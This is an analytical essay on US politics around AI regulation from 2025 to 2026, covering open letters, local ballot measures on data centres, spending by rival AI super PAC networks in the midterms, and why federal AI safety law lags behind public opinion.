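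Most voters can't have followed any of this, so public opinion probably mattered mainly as a risk senators had in mind. The letters to them came from governors and attorneys general, whose own powers were at stake. Their success suggests that an argument about children and states' rights can outweigh the argument about China among Republican legislators. But they were defending existing laws, which is a different task from persuading the same senators to impose a new federal requirement on AI developers.

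The push for preemption continued after the moratorium's defeat. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", the Tribune reports.

### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, and none of the leading companies stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

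Judging by the search data, the first two seem to have done little to mobilise the public. Their effect on governments is harder to assess. In the autumn of 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain held an international summit on AI safety, but both governments might have acted anyway, since ChatGPT had put AI on their agendas. The 2023 extinction statement was useful to other campaigners such as ControlAI, which could still show it to British parliamentarians years later.

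A letter also leaves most readers with nothing to do except sign it. In 2023, people who agreed that AI labs should pause could not vote for any official who was about to decide the matter.

### Data centres on the ballot

Opponents of data centres have usually had such an official, and sometimes a ballot measure to vote on. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The side opposing development won 40. Some measures banned data centres, and others paused construction, limited energy use, required voter approval before construction or only advised officials to act. Trackers disagree about the exact count.

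The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down extra review of industrial projects, including data centres. That measure was arguably the closest to a safety standard, since it would have set conditions on projects instead of stopping them. But a single vote is very little evidence, and voters may have disliked reviewing other industries.

The 40 victories came in places that aren't typical, because a measure generally reaches the ballot where opponents have already organised, often against a particular project. Polls suggest that voters in many other places would also reject data centres, but probably by smaller margins.

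The campaigns were mainly about the local effects of data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in August and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

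An opponent who worries about water or noise gets what she wants if the company builds in another county, but the location doesn't affect how safe the company's AI model is.

The same costs dominated election advertising. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that candidates in both parties made largely the same case, that data centres get too many tax breaks and raise electricity bills. In Wisconsin, a group supporting the Democrat David Crowley promised that he would stop AI data centres from making energy bills "skyrocket". In Florida, the Republican Byron Donalds promised to protect families from centres that "jack up utility rates". By late September, more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements on the subject, according to an analysis described in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026).

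The two parties' spending then diverged. NPR reports that from January to August, the Republican side spent about $22 million on advertisements mentioning data centres and the Democratic side $21 million. For the general election as a whole, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) gives $28 million for Republicans and $140 million for Democrats. The two counts overlap and may not cover the same races, but that probably can't explain such a large change. Republicans were divided, with President Trump defending data centres and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas calling for restrictions. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, couldn't find a commercial that made an openly positive case for data centres when Otterbein and Thompson asked for one.

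### Super PACs and advertisements that left AI out

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. Its backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. The other, Public First, wanted stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.

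Public First, the network that favoured regulation, spent more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts their spending at over $63 million and at least $54 million respectively.

Most advertisements from AI-funded super PACs didn't explicitly mention AI, the Texas Tribune reports, so voters often couldn't have guessed what the money was for. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, noted that one of Leading the Future's first ads, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, didn't either. The table compares that ad with four others from the 2026 campaign.

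| Advertisement | Who ran it | What it argued | Did it mention AI? | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Chris Gober, Texas | Leading the Future's network | He is a "Trump conservative" who supports technology investment to defeat China | No | Won the primary |
| For Jessica Steinmann, Texas | Leading the Future's network | She will advance American innovation, back the police and make life affordable | No | Won the primary |
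| Against Alex Bores, New York | Leading the Future's network | He has taken help from disgraced billionaires and shouldn't shape AI safety for children | Yes | Lost the primary |
| For Roger Marshall, Kansas | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | AI is good, and left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit | Yes | Lost the general election |
| Against Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | Democrats or their allies | She has the support of an AI super PAC | Yes | Lost the general election |

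The group wanted friendly legislators and knew how voters felt about the industry, so it made sense to leave AI out of the advertisements. The victories of Gober and Steinmann are therefore not evidence that voters prefer light regulation.

Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to be open about their safety procedures and to report safety incidents promptly. Leading the Future attacked him without telling voters that safety rules were a bad idea. In one advertisement, it even took for granted that somebody should be shaping AI safety. The group brought up the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, whose super PAC had once supported Bores, and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" (News Times, 2026).

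Bores lost his Democratic primary in June. According to NDTV Profit, the AI network Public First spent $15 million for him, while another, Leading the Future, spent $8 million against him. These figures don't fit well with the view, held by many people, that his loss was a victory for the industry's money. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), for example, write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he was "buried by Big Tech's coffers". He may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

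Still, the race hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected strongly, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. The group's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, later said he wouldn't give again.

The money could also do harm by giving a candidate's opponents something to attack. Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Buckhout win her Republican primary (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*), and her opponents then used that support against her (Tech Oversight, 2026, *The AI Election*). A group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost.

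### What the midterm results can and can't settle

Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, 41 of whom won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the figures. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won.

These rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It should expect about 41 winners (40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4) even if its advertisements change no votes. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

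White's count of competitive races looks much worse for the AI industry. Crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve races called by the next morning. They spent $74.7 million on those losses, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race. The largest AI loss was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite between $4.1 million and $4.8 million of AI money, depending on the count.

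Sledge reports that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed think that public hostility scared the networks off. That may be part of the reason, but Leading the Future was already concentrating on open Republican primaries in Texas by April, before the Bores primary. Some were in districts where the nominee would almost certainly win in November. A primary has fewer voters, so the same money goes further. The political scientist Brian Roberts told the Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits".

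It is also unclear how much AI helped the Democrats. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. In The Conversation's August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and some of this link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But voters who liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted her view of data centres, and people angry about high bills may have blamed both the data centres and the party in power. The same election also brought Democratic gains that few people would attribute to AI.

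Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The count shows that professionals with money at stake expected the message to work. Tech Oversight argues that this many campaigns can't all be wrong, because campaigns test messages before they pay to air them. But they could all be wrong if they relied on the same consultants or on tests that measured what voters liked to hear.

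Some Republicans drew lessons about particular arguments. The lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" argument didn't resonate in places where her party needed it to. An election result can't confirm that, because candidates who talked about China also differed from the winners in party and in many other ways.

Researchers could compare neighbouring areas on either side of a television market's border, where similar voters saw different advertisements. If Democrats gained more on the side with more advertisements about data centres, the advertisements probably helped.

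### Why the law lags behind opinion

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Congress had passed no comparable requirement. In spring 2026, the Texas Tribune reported that hundreds of AI bills had stalled because Republican leaders showed little interest in federal regulation.

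The accord doesn't seem to have satisfied the public. In a poll of Georgia's likely voters that began eight days later, nearly seven in ten wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. In Wlezien's thermostatic model, people want less regulation when they think they have received some. Either Georgians hadn't heard of the accord or they didn't count a promise as regulation. Without an earlier poll with the same question, we can't rule out that demand fell from an even higher level.

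California and New York went further than the federal government. California adopted its law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar one, the RAISE Act, that December. Lawmakers settled the RAISE Act's final form in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are binding, unlike the accord, but they mostly require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Neither requires companies to pass an independent test before releasing a model, though people support roughly that requirement in polls.

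Low salience is the most familiar explanation for the gap. Hardly anyone in Cygnal's post-election poll said that AI had driven their vote. Yet when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, Mills reports. A legislator who ignores such voters may annoy them without losing their votes. Low salience leaves the decision to politicians and organised groups, but it doesn't prevent legislation. New York and California passed their laws when AI was even less salient.

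Lobbying explains more about what the laws contain. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private chat in which nine Democratic state legislators compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said that he and his co-sponsor dropped outside audits from the RAISE Act because that section had become too weak, and other members of the chat feared it would set the upper limit for later laws elsewhere. Another member, Monique Priestley of Vermont, said that often only one or two people in a statehouse lead on AI, and they face some of the world's largest companies. Even so, the industry lost the moratorium vote and couldn't stop the RAISE Act. It is also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president gave money to opposing networks.

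Lobbyists have an easier task in Congress, where they only need to block a bill. Most federal laws need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Leading the Future's spokesman made that point after the election.

AI safety standards are technical, which probably helps opponents weaken them without voters noticing. A voter can easily tell whether her town has banned a data centre. She is much less likely to notice that a bill no longer requires outside audits, or to know whether an auditor chosen by the company is as good as one chosen by the government. But this complexity doesn't explain why Congress has passed no AI safety standards, since voters don't follow the details of aircraft certification either, and aircraft still have to be certified.

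Party leadership best explains why two states acted and Congress didn't. Both states have Democratic legislatures, while the leaders who decide which bills get a vote in Congress belonged to the party of a president who wants minimal rules. This explanation is incomplete, because the same leaders couldn't get Congress to preempt state laws.

Experts disagree about whether the election will change any of this. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expected policymakers to fear angering an industry that spends so much. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters. Two politicians' positions slightly support his view. Leading the Future backed Donalds in Florida and Ben McAdams in Utah with large sums, yet both came out for AI rules. Donalds wants them at the state level, while McAdams wants federal ones.

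What the new Congress does will help show which explanation is right. If party leadership is the main obstacle, the Democratic House should pass a testing bill that the Senate rejects or Trump vetoes. If the problem was low salience, AI's rise up the list of priorities should persuade some Republican leaders to support testing too. If lobbying matters most, Congress may pass a law called a safety standard that lets companies choose their own tests.
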